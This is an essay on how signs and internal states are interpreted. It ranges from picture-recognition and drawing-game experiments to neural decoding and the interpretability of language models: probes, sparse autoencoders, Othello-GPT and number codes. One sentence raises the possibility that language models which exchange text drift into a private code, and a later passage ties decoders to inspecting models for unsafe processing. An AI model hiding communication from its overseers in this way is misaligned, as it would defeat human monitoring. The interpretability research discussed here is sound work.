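Pictures might be easier to recognise than unfamiliar signs, since their makers usually want them to look like something. In *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, Hochberg and Brooks (1962) tested whether recognising pictures takes training by studying a boy who had been taught words using only toys and other solid objects. His parents kept pictures away from him as far as they could and never named one in his hearing. He still saw billboards from the car, a Japanese print on a wall and, six times by accident, a picture book.

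At about 19 months the boy began to look for pictures. He glimpsed a horse on a television in the next room and shouted "dog", and he pointed at a transfer on his high chair and said "baby". His parents could no longer easily ignore this, so testing began. He was shown 21 pictures of objects such as shoes, cars, dolls and keys, and he nearly always saw the line drawing of an object before any photograph of it. Two judges who hadn't been in the room listened to tape recordings and decided which object he was naming each time. They knew only that each answer was one of eight names, which could come in any order and be repeated. For the line drawings alone, the judges made more correct identifications than chance would explain (p < 0.01). Hochberg and Brooks suspected that the judges had sometimes heard "shoe" when the boy was saying "thank you" for the card.

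One child is enough to show that a person can recognise outline drawings without lessons. Hochberg and Brooks suggest that we respond to lines on paper much as we have learned to respond to the edges of real surfaces. If so, the boy used his ordinary vision and needed no separate code for pictures. This is probably the best experimental evidence for transparency. But his success depended on having eyes like the artist's and on already knowing shoes and dolls. It also shows only that he could tell what the drawings looked like, which, as with the line left by Putnam's ant, is not the same as telling what they represent.

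Cross-cultural studies, however, seemed to show that people have to learn to perceive pictures. In 1960, William Hudson published a study of how groups in Africa saw depth in pictures. In his best-known drawing, a hunter aims a spear at an antelope, and a small elephant stands between them on the page, on a hill meant to look distant. Hudson asked which animal was nearer to the hunter and took the answer "elephant" as a sign that the viewer saw the picture as flat. In *Pictorial Perception and Culture* (1972), Deregowski concluded from experiments in Africa that people of different cultures perceive pictures differently, and that perceiving them takes some form of learning.

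Hochberg and Brooks had already noted that Hudson's study tested how people judge positions in space, not whether they recognise objects. A viewer who says that the elephant is nearer has recognised the elephant. Critics have also complained that sparse outline drawings omit many of the depth cues in a real scene, such as shading and texture, so a "flat" answer may be a reasonable reading of a poor picture. The two sets of findings are compatible if people recognise familiar objects in pictures without training but have to learn some of the ways artists show distance. That would fit the Mercator map, where someone can recognise a lake but misjudge its size.

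### Sounds that strangers understood

Spoken words rarely resemble what they mean, but people can invent sounds that do. Perlman and Lupyan (2018), in *People Can Create Iconic Vocalizations to Communicate Various Meanings to Naïve Listeners*, ran a contest in which people recorded wordless sounds for 30 meanings such as "tiger", "sleep", "many" and "that". Some contestants acted out whole scenes, such as making a fire and boiling water for "cook". Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Novel vocalizations are understood across cultures*, played people around the world the three recordings for each meaning that American listeners had guessed best.

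| | Online experiment | Experiment in person |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 843, with 25 languages | 143, with 6 languages |
| Meanings | 30 | 12, all easy to picture |
| Choices for each sound | 6 written words | 12 pictures |
| Score expected by chance | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Average score | 64.6% | 55.0% |
| Lowest and highest groups | Thai 52.1%, English 74.1% | Brazilian Portuguese 33.8%, German 63.1% |
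| Hardest and easiest meanings | "that" 34.5%, "sleep" 98.6% | "fruit" 27.5%, "child" 85.5% |

Every language group beat chance overall. Knowing English helped a little, because all the contestants spoke it, but online listeners who reported no second language averaged about 60%. Among listeners tested in person, the three groups from largely oral societies scored 34% to 43%, and the others scored 57% to 63%. The higher-scoring groups included Berber-speaking university students in Morocco, so distance from English can't explain the gap. Ćwiek and colleagues suggest that schooling makes people better at formal tests, or that the internet has brought some groups into contact with more cultures.

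The scores also depended on what the sounds stood for. In the experiment with pictures, listeners were right 72% of the time for people and animals but only 39% for other things. A speaker can imitate the noises that babies and tigers make, but a knife makes hardly any noise, so the speaker has to imitate something people do with it, and the listener has to guess the action.

These results are far better than those for sign languages, but the tasks were very different. Suppose that a listener without a list of answers must choose among 10,000 equally likely meanings. That takes log<sub>2</sub>(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits of information, whereas choosing among six takes log<sub>2</sub>(6) ≈ 2.6 bits. The list supplies the other 10.7 bits, about four fifths of the information needed. The online experiment also drew its wrong answers at random from the other 29 meanings, so many of them would have been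 easy to dismiss. A listener who had to choose between "tiger", "lion" and "bear" might have done much worse.

Ćwiek and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of answers makes communication much simpler than it usually is. Their results are still good evidence that people can agree on the meanings of new sounds without a shared language, particularly where the situation limits what the speaker might mean. But they don't show how clear a sound's meaning is by itself, because the percentage of correct answers depends on the listener and the alternatives as well as the sound.

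### Drawings that stop looking like things

People who communicate repeatedly can make their signs less transparent without intending to. Simon Garrod, Nicolas Fay and their colleagues studied this with a game like Pictionary, in which one player draws a concept and another tries to identify it. The same concepts recur throughout the game. A player might first draw a museum with columns, a dinosaur and visitors. If her partner gets it right, she can draw just the columns and part of the dinosaur next time, and a few rounds later three upright lines may be enough.

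The first drawing has to look enough like a museum to bring one to mind. A later drawing only has to remind the partner of the earlier one. Since detail takes time to draw, players leave out whatever their partners no longer need. The partners can easily follow each small change, but a newcomer sees only the three lines and not the drawings that led to them.

Repeated contact seems to matter more than copying. *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties* describes how Garrod and colleagues compared interacting pairs with chains of five people. Each person in a chain saw the previous person's finished drawings, then made drawings for the next person. Only the pairs' drawings became simpler. Newcomers also had difficulty learning the drawings, perhaps because they had not helped to simplify them and didn't know what the originals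 looked like.

In another drawing game, groups of three players were isolated from other groups. *Style of pictorial representation is shaped by intergroup contact* reports that their detailed pictures turned into simple lines and abstract shapes that no longer resembled anything, and that outsiders generally needed knowledge specific to the group to interpret them. The same happened in groups of nine, so small group size wasn't the cause. The drawings changed differently when groups had contact with each other. A player who may have to draw for a stranger has a reason to keep some of the detail, since the stranger hasn't seen the earlier rounds.

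Signs need not lose all resemblance to what they mean. In *Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning*, pairs of players repeatedly drew and identified objects from a set of eight that looked much alike. A drawing's meaning depended on both its appearance and what the pair had drawn before. In a vocal version of charades, described by Perlman, Dale and Lupyan (2015) in *Iconicity can ground the creation of vocal symbols*, pairs quickly settled on stable sounds for 18 meanings. People who had not played could still work out what the sounds meant, and they did better when a sound was closer to a typical imitation of its meaning.

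In a study published in 2005, Bruno Galantucci made it hard from the start for people to use signs that looked like what they meant. Pairs of players in separate rooms had to coordinate their moves in a video game. They could communicate only through a pad that distorted their pen strokes, which made letters and ordinary drawings useless. Pairs still developed working signs through trial and error, but different pairs developed different ones, so an onlooker who understood one pair's signs couldn't rely on them to read another's. Language models that often exchange text could also drift into a private code.

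### A message for readers who share almost nothing

In 1972 NASA launched the space probe Pioneer 10 on a path that would take it out of the solar system. It carried a metal plaque for anyone who might find it. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Frank Drake designed the plaque, and Linda Salzman Sagan made the artwork. It shows a diagram of a hydrogen atom, a row of circles for the Sun and its planets, and a man and a woman in front of an outline of the probe. A line with an arrowhead shows the probe's route from the third planet.

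The designers tried to use only knowledge that any scientific civilisation would have. Hydrogen is the most common element in the universe and emits radio waves about 21 cm long, so the plaque uses that wavelength as its unit of length. Marks beside the woman give her height in binary as 8 units, or about 168 cm. But a reader has to recognise the diagram as hydrogen, realise that it defines a unit, and see that some of the marks are numbers. A physicist from another planet might eventually work this out, but it would be more like breaking a code than looking at a picture.

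The art historian Ernst Gombrich doubted even the simpler parts of the plaque. He pointed out in *Scientific American* the same year that the finders would need eyes sensitive to the same light as ours. He also objected to the arrow, a conventional sign that would mean nothing to creatures who had never had anything like bows and arrows. People find it obvious which way an arrow points, and the designers apparently didn't notice that they were relying on a convention. None of the experiments above could have tested the plaque properly, because every available participant was human.

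The finders might still work out which way the probe had travelled without relying on the arrowhead. They would have the probe itself, and could match it to the small drawing of it at one end of the line. If they realised that the line was a route, they could infer that the probe had come from the other end.

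## What decoders and probes show about brains, chips and networks

Unlike the Pioneer plaque, the firing patterns in a brain and the activations in a network weren't made for outside readers. A person can learn very little from glancing at a long list of numbers, so researchers usually train a decoder to interpret it. A decoder may be able to tell from a volunteer's brain activity whether she is looking at a face or a house, but that alone may not show that the activity represents faces and houses.

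In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) define the decoder's dictum as the claim that if a researcher can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, she has strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argue that the dictum is false, but think decoding is useful when other evidence supports it.

### From decoding to representing

In a typical experiment, volunteers look at striped patches that tilt left or right while a scanner records activity in their visual cortex. The scanner uses functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity and gives one reading for each small block of tissue, called a voxel. The experimenter trains a linear decoder, also called a classifier, on some of the trials to separate the patterns for left and right, then tests it on the rest. If the decoder beats chance, the patterns carry information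 about the tilt.

Neuroscientists get from there to the claim that the patterns represent tilt by a further argument, which Ritchie and colleagues think they often leave unstated. If one part of the brain encodes the tilt, some later part must be able to decode it. A neuron roughly adds up weighted signals from other neurons, much as a linear classifier adds up weighted inputs, so the brain can probably extract whatever a linear classifier can. Researchers who reason this way avoid non-linear decoders because they are too powerful and, like Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted maps, may do the computation themselves.

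Even a linear classifier is powerful enough to use any difference between trials labeled "left" and trials labeled "right", including one that no other part of the brain responds to. It has the same general form as a neuron, but nothing makes it weigh the same signals as the brain. The labels make this hard to notice, because the classifier will output "left" or "right" whatever it is responding to. The experimenter can't tell from a high score which difference produced it.

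### Evidence from the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is a good place to check the dictum because neuroscientists already know a lot about how its cells encode tilt. Decoders predict tilt well from fMRI recordings of V1, but nobody is sure how. Cells that respond most to the same tilt sit together in columns, and a typical voxel is too coarse to pick out single columns. Some voxels may contain slightly more cells tuned to one tilt, or different parts of V1 may respond more strongly to different tilts. The decoder may even rely on responses to the edges of the patch. V1 does represent tilt, so the decoder's success points to the right conclusion, but the decoder may be using a pattern in the recordings that the brain doesn't use.

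Decoding accuracy can be a misleading guide to which brain area specializes in a feature. Most cells in an area called V5 respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of those in V1. Yet when Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI, they reached 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in V5, so ranking the areas by accuracy would wrongly pick V1 as the motion specialist. A decoder's failure can also mislead. Dubois and colleagues couldn't decode the identity of a face from fMRI recordings of certain face-sensitive areas in macaques, although recordings from single cells show that those areas strongly represent identity.

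Checking whether decoded information is related to people's behaviour helps show whether the brain uses it. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher asked volunteers to distinguish shapes, and found that they could decode a shape's category from one part of the visual cortex only when the volunteer answered correctly, and from another part equally well whether or not the answer was correct. This suggests that the volunteers' answers depended on the first part. But Ritchie and colleagues don't think a link with behaviour is enough, because a region can carry information that merely accompanies the information the brain uses.

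Ritchie and colleagues would prefer researchers to predict behaviour from the layout of the activity patterns, using a psychological model of how people decide. For example, people categorise a picture faster when the activity pattern it evokes lies further from the classifier's boundary, as we would expect if clear cases are easier than borderline ones. This is better evidence than a high decoding score, because it tests a specific idea about how the brain uses the patterns. It is still only a correlation, and they say that such results don't yet justify conclusions about representation.

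### A chip that engineers understand

Neuroscientists have no known correct account of how a brain works against which to check their methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried popular neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours, although they simulated only the start of each game. They counted a transistor switching on as a neuron firing.

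| Method | Result | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some removals stop only one game | Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few vary strongly with brightness | The five examples have no direct connection with brightness |
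| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Use one region's past activity to predict another's | Registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which stores results. In *Pitfall*, the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | The first finding is right and the second is wrong |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | The signals are real, but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

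The brightness result bears most directly on the decoder's dictum. Those transistors could help an inspector predict the latest pixel's brightness, even though they aren't directly related to it. Jonas and Kording suspect this is because the transistors' activity differs between stages of the game, as the picture does.

The removals are more worrying, because they do test whether the chip needs a part. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three. The other 385 were each needed by only one or two of the games. If removing a transistor stopped only *Donkey Kong*, an inspector would learn that the game depends on it, but not what it does. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake, because no part of the chip is specific to that game.

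The comparison is a little unfair to neuroscience. A good experimenter tries to choose tasks that isolate one operation, and Jonas and Kording accept that the removals might have been more informative if the chip had performed the same sum at every step. They also think that someone who understood binary code well and could control the circuit's inputs might be able to find an adder by looking for one, so already knowing the semantic rule would help.

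### Random labels and random networks

Researchers can record every number in an artificial network, but they have no plan of what training has built, so they can use controls to check their methods. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced an influential one, the control task, in 2019. A researcher gives each word a random label and trains a probe to predict these labels from the network's activations. The network can't have learned the labels, so if the probe predicts them well, the probe must have memorised them. She could then learn little about the network from the probe's success on a real property such as part of speech.

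More recent controls test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that doesn't require the researcher to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation **x** as a sum of directions from a long list:

**x** ≈ *z*<sub>1</sub>**d**<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>**d**<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>*m*</sub>**d**<sub>*m*</sub>.

Each **d** is a direction, and each *z* is the amount of it to add. The list may contain tens of thousands of directions, but the design makes nearly every *z* zero for any one input. Researchers hope each of these rarely active components corresponds to one concept. To label a component, they usually show a language model some passages that activate the component and ask what the passages have in common. They then score the label by how well a language model can use it to pick out the words that activate the component.

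These scores depend less on training than one might expect. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The copies were useless at predicting text, but in many settings the labels for their components scored about as well as those for the trained models' components. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

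A likely reason is that a random network still preserves much of the structure of its input. If the word "dog" always starts as the same vector, some component may be active whenever "dog" appears. The label "the word *dog*" would then be accurate, but it would describe the text, not anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues found that components from random networks responded mainly to one or a few words at every depth, whereas those from trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. The score didn't capture this difference, though it did better with small models, where the gap between trained and random networks was wider.

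Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language models unchanged but made parts of the autoencoders random. In one version they froze the directions at random values, in another they froze the weights that determine which inputs activate each component, and in a third they let the directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. These versions scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well single components matched known concepts.

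The third version is a weaker control than it sounds, because it still left plenty of room for learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But a direction within this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its starting point. That is far higher than the score of about 0.02 that two random directions would typically have in the smaller model.

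Korznikov and colleagues ran a test that is harder to dismiss, because they used artificial data and knew the right answer. They built activations with 100 entries by combining about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. The rebuilt activations still captured about 71% of the variation in the originals. The fourth design, which Heap and colleagues had mainly used, recovered 43% of the directions.

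### When the label matches the source

Even with a trained network, a probe may succeed because of how the researcher chose the examples. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether the language model Qwen3-14B has distinct internal states for three kinds of reasoning: deductive (working out what must follow from premises), inductive (generalising from examples) and abductive (looking for the best explanation). For each kind, they took 250 problems from a different published test. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

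But a probe also identified which test a problem came from with 100% accuracy. All the deductive problems came from one test, all the inductive ones from another and all the abductive ones from a third, so both probes were sorting the problems into the same three groups. Either could have relied on the tests' vocabulary, subject matter or layout. Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations whatever a regression could predict from the source test, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. A probe trained on what was left scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

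Sahoo and colleagues go too far in concluding that format explains the entire separation. Removing whatever the source predicts is roughly the same as subtracting each test's average activation. If the model had a distinct state for deduction, that state would be part of the deductive test's average, and the subtraction would remove it along with the format. So the probe would probably have fallen to chance whether or not the model had such a state. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and they leave a milder version that doesn't use the source to future work.

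Their experiment still shows that the original 100% result was not evidence of distinct kinds of reasoning. Getting that evidence would require problems of all three kinds with the same layout and similar vocabulary, as they recommend.

### How an intervention tests use

Controls can show that a decoder's success means less than it seemed to, but they can't show that a system uses the information. For that, researchers usually intervene. Suppose a monkey has to report which way most of the dots on a screen are drifting, and a neuroscientist thinks that certain cells in V5 represent leftward motion. She could test this as follows:

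1. She records the cells and checks that they fire more when the dots drift left. This shows only that they carry information.
2. She works out what else should happen if she is right. If later parts of the brain treat this firing as a sign of leftward motion, extra firing should make the monkey report "left" more often, even when the dots drift right.
3. She stimulates the cells on some trials, chosen at random, without changing the dots.
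4. She compares the monkey's reports with and without stimulation.
5. She stimulates other cells by the same amount. If this also produces more reports of "left", her result may have nothing to do with leftward motion.
6. She silences the original cells and checks that the monkey gets worse at judging leftward motion but can still do other visual tasks.

Baker and colleagues consider interventions on this area crucial to the case that it represents motion. There is similar evidence that the fusiform face area, part of the human visual system, represents faces. Electrical stimulation there makes people see something like a face, and damage to it impairs face recognition while leaving other visual abilities intact.

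The fifth step is especially important with language models, since a large enough push in any direction can change what a model writes. Sahoo and colleagues took problems that Qwen3-14B had got wrong and pushed its activations from one kind of reasoning towards another. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for pushes of the same size in 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives *p* = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) ≈ 0.286. This isn't good evidence that the direction controls reasoning, though with at most 15 problems it isn't strong evidence against the idea either.

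A successful intervention doesn't guarantee that the researcher has found the network's own components. Korznikov and colleagues also measured how well autoencoders can make targeted changes to a model's behaviour. Partly random versions scored 0.73, and ordinary ones scored 0.72. With tens of thousands of directions, even a partly random set may contain some that produce the desired change.

### Why the content can remain open

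Even when an intervention passes every check, its result may fit more than one label. The cells that trigger a frog's strike, for example, could represent food or small moving objects. Because the two usually occur together in a pond, both labels predict that the frog will strike when a researcher stimulates those cells, and repeating the test won't show which label is right.

She could try objects that have one property but not the other. Baker and colleagues discuss reports that frogs respond to cardboard cutouts shaped and moving roughly like worms just as they do to real worms. This suggests that frogs detect prey using features that the cardboard shares with worms, unless the unnatural stimulus triggers a different mechanism. But it doesn't settle what the frog's internal state represents. One person can say that it represents food and the frog mistook the cardboard for food, while another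 can say that it correctly represented a small moving object. They could agree about all of the frog's neural activity and behavior and still disagree about whether it made a mistake. To decide between them, we need a view about what the state is for.

Someone inspecting a language model can separate correlated properties more easily, because they can write as many new inputs as they like. For example, they could rewrite a deductive problem in the layout of an abductive one and check whether the supposed deduction direction responds to the reasoning or the layout. Such tests can considerably narrow down what the direction represents, but only among the alternatives the inspector has thought of.

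### What different fields ask for

Whether the decoder's dictum is a mistake depends partly on what a researcher means by "represent". Baker and colleagues distinguish three uses of the word.

| Standard | What the state must do | Typical evidence | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Vary with something else | A correlation | Machine learning |
| Usability | Hold relevant information in a form that the system could use | A successful linear decoder | Neuroscience and machine learning |
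| Use | Affect what the system does | An intervention | Philosophy, some neuroscience and, increasingly, mechanistic interpretability |

By the first standard, the dictum is almost trivially true, because even a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. By the second, a linear decoder gives reasonable evidence of representation if the system itself can read information linearly. The dictum fails most clearly by the third.

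Baker and colleagues don't think the third standard is always best. An engineer who wants to reuse a network's activations for a new task needs only usable information, whether or not the original network used it. The third standard also excludes some states that will matter later. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound may be unable to use it until she learns the language.

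Problems arise when researchers' evidence meets one standard but their conclusions require another. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues informally asked visitors to their poster which standard they used when thinking about representations and which they used in their publications. Some thought in terms of use but published on usability, or thought in terms of usability but published on information. Nobody said they published to a more demanding standard than the one they used in their thinking.

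An inspector looking for unsafe processing in a language model will usually need evidence that the model uses the information she finds in it. But if she is worried about what the model could do after further training, information it could use matters too, and a decoder is a sensible way to look for it.

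## Experiments in which the assumed format changed the reading

If a researcher assumes the wrong code, a decoder can fail even when the activations contain the information and the network uses it. In a few cases, researchers have read the same network, or similar ones, under different assumptions, and one reading turned out much better than another. In these cases we can ask what the first researchers didn't know, and whether they could have noticed that their assumption was wrong without already knowing the right code.

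### A board game learned from lists of moves

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares, without the rules or pictures of the board. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterward.

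To find out whether the activations represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. A non-linear probe with one extra layer misclassified only 1.7%. They concluded that the network represented the board, but in a form that was non-linear "in an essential way".

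The linear probe recovered very little information about disc colour, less than you might assume from its error rate. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used the information the non-linear probe had found. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes per board, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. For boards that no legal game could produce, the adjustment reduced the average from 2.59 mistakes to 0.06.

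In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) examined the same network with different labels. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
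| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The new labels also made interventions simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. This left 0.10 mistakes per board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 mistakes per board.

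### Why a linear probe missed the colours

Suppose that *m* is +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and that *t* is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If the network stores *m* and *t* along separate directions, a linear probe can give each disc a score of *am* + *bt* + *c* and classify it as black if the score is positive.

| Disc | Player to move | *m* | *t* | Score |
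|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | *a* + *b* + *c* |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | −*a* − *b* + *c* |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −*a* + *b* + *c* |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | *a* − *b* + *c* |

The two scores for black discs add up to 2*c*, and so do the two for white discs. For the probe to work, both black scores must be positive and both white scores negative, which no values of *a*, *b* and *c* allow. But a non-linear probe can combine *m* and *t* to get the colour. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda speculates that Li and colleagues' probe did this. If so, the non-linearity they attributed to the network was in the probe.

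Someone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white. Both sets of labels therefore carry the same information, and the earlier reading in terms of black and white wasn't simply false. Nanda and colleagues say that their results add to the earlier ones rather than contradict them. They also use an example from physics to show that whether a representation is linear depends on what we take it to represent. If a neuron's activity equals the square of the distance between two objects, the neuron represents the squared distance linearly but the distance non-linearly. Newton's law of gravity uses the square, so that might be the more natural content for a network that calculates gravitational forces. In Othello, "mine" and "yours" seem the better labels because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players.

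The first researchers didn't know that the code for a colour reverses with every move. Their interventions couldn't have revealed this, because they worked almost as well as the later ones. Nanda was suspicious because he thought that anyone who understood the network should be able to control it with simpler methods. He looked at individual units and found one that responded on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were swapped. He then trained separate probes for odd and even moves. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exact opposites.

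A researcher who suspected that the code might change from move to move could have split the moves this way without knowing the right labels. A general theory of how networks store information also helped. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the non-linear probe was doing a calculation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, an author of both papers, had expected the representation to be truly non-linear. But everyone involved knew the rules of Othello. Someone who had never heard of the game would have had no labels to try, and splitting the moves wouldn't have supplied them.

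Even the better labels don't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could recover the whole board. Editing its representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, so it may use more than one method to find legal moves.

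Later work has supported the general finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that newly trained networks, including one with a single layer, could also be read using the labels based on whose turn it is. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests a wider range of models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and reports up to 99% accuracy at identifying board positions without any supervision linking moves to the board.

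### Digits on a circle

The Othello researchers began with the wrong labels. An inspector studying representations of numbers can have the right labels and still misinterpret the distances between them.

Suppose a network represents a two-digit number with two circles of radius 1, one for each digit. The ten digits are spaced 36° apart around each circle, so 9 is next to 0. The straight-line distance between digits *k* steps apart is 2 sin(18° × *k*), which is 0.618 for neighbours and 2 for opposites such as 0 and 5. If the circles lie at right angles to each other in activation space, the distance between two numbers is √(*a*² + *b*²), where *a* is the distance between their tens digits and *b* is the distance between their units digits.

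| Numbers | Numerical difference | Distance between vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 51 | 1 | 0.618 |
| 50 and 49 | 1 | √(0.618² + 0.618²) = 0.874 |
| 50 and 40 | 10 | 0.618 |
| 50 and 55 | 5 | 2.000 |
| 00 and 99 | 99 | 0.874 |

An inspector who assumes that the distance between vectors represents numerical difference would conclude that 50 is closer to 40 than to 49, and that 0 is as close to 99 as 49 is to 50. Measuring the vectors more precisely wouldn't help her, because her measurements are already correct and her mistake is in how she interprets them.

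She could discover her mistake without being told the code. If the vectors represented points along a line, the two at the ends would have fewer neighbours than the rest, but in this code every number has four nearest neighbours. She might then work out that there are two circles of ten steps each. But she could still start counting at any of ten places on each circle, go round each in either direction, and treat either circle as the tens. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 800 ways to assign numbers to vectors, all of which fit the distances equally well.

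### Evidence for a separate code for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, got their first clue that models represent numbers digit by digit from wrong answers. When they asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers, most of its answers that were wrong were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model stored the value of a number with a little noise, we would expect most errors to be close to the right answer. The model was also no better at comparing numbers that differed only in their hundreds digit (92% correct) than numbers that differed only in their units digit (94%).

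The experiment used circular probes to look for a digit code inside the models. Each probe finds two directions along which an activation's coordinates give a digit's place on a circle. The experiment tested every base from 2 to 14, because a number has different digits in each base. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of new numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Base 5 gave 67% and 72%, and no other base gave more than 16%. Placing the whole value on one large circle worked for fewer than 1% of numbers.

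Mistral receives numbers one digit at a time, which might encourage a digit-based code. But Llama receives every number below 1,000 as a single unit, so how the text is split can't be the whole explanation.

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the circles. They asked it to add 0 to a number and reversed the activation along both of a digit's directions, which should move the digit halfway round its circle. Reversing the tens digit of 375, for example, should give 325. The model gave the intended number only 10–15% of the time, although about half of its answers came close. A similar edit that assumed a linear code produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the circles matter, but Levy and Geva had to make the reversed part 19 times as large as the original, so they may have pushed the activations well outside their normal range.

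### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models as they added pairs of numbers below 100. They started by looking for any regular pattern in GPT-J's activations for numbers up to 360. They found patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and for numbers below 100 they also found a direction along which the activations rose steadily. They proposed that the activation for a number *a* is roughly

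**h**(*a*) = **C** × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where **C** is a matrix fitted to the data. Each value of *T* adds a circle that *a* goes round once every *T* numbers. Combining a circle with a straight line gives a helix, like a spiral staircase.

The researchers chose the longest period, 100, partly because we write numbers in base 10, so what they already knew about numbers influenced the code they found. The search for patterns was also sensitive to small choices, since the pattern that repeats every two numbers appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361.

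Kantamneni and Tegmark have stronger causal evidence than Levy and Geva. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the one their helix formula gives for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score 86% as much as inserting the right number's real activation did. A polynomial with as many terms raised it only 37% as much, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no useful effect.

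GPT-J's mistakes also resembled Llama's. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was exactly ten too low 46% of the time and exactly ten too high 28% of the time.

### Whether the two codes differ

The circle with period 10 is the same as Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit, but the circle with period 100 differs from a circle for the tens digit. A circle for the tens digit would have all the numbers from 40 to 49 at one point, and 50 would be 36° further on. On a circle with period 100, each number is 3.6° further on than the last.

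This difference affects how much distances would mislead an inspector. If only the unit circles with periods 10 and 100 are used, the number 50 is 0.618 from 40 and 0.621 from 49, so it is almost equally close to both. The other circles and the straight line would change these distances. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, numbers further apart in value generally had activations further apart, but the distances also showed a striking pattern that repeated every ten numbers. An inspector who relied on these distances would often be right about which numbers were far apart but could be wrong about which were close.

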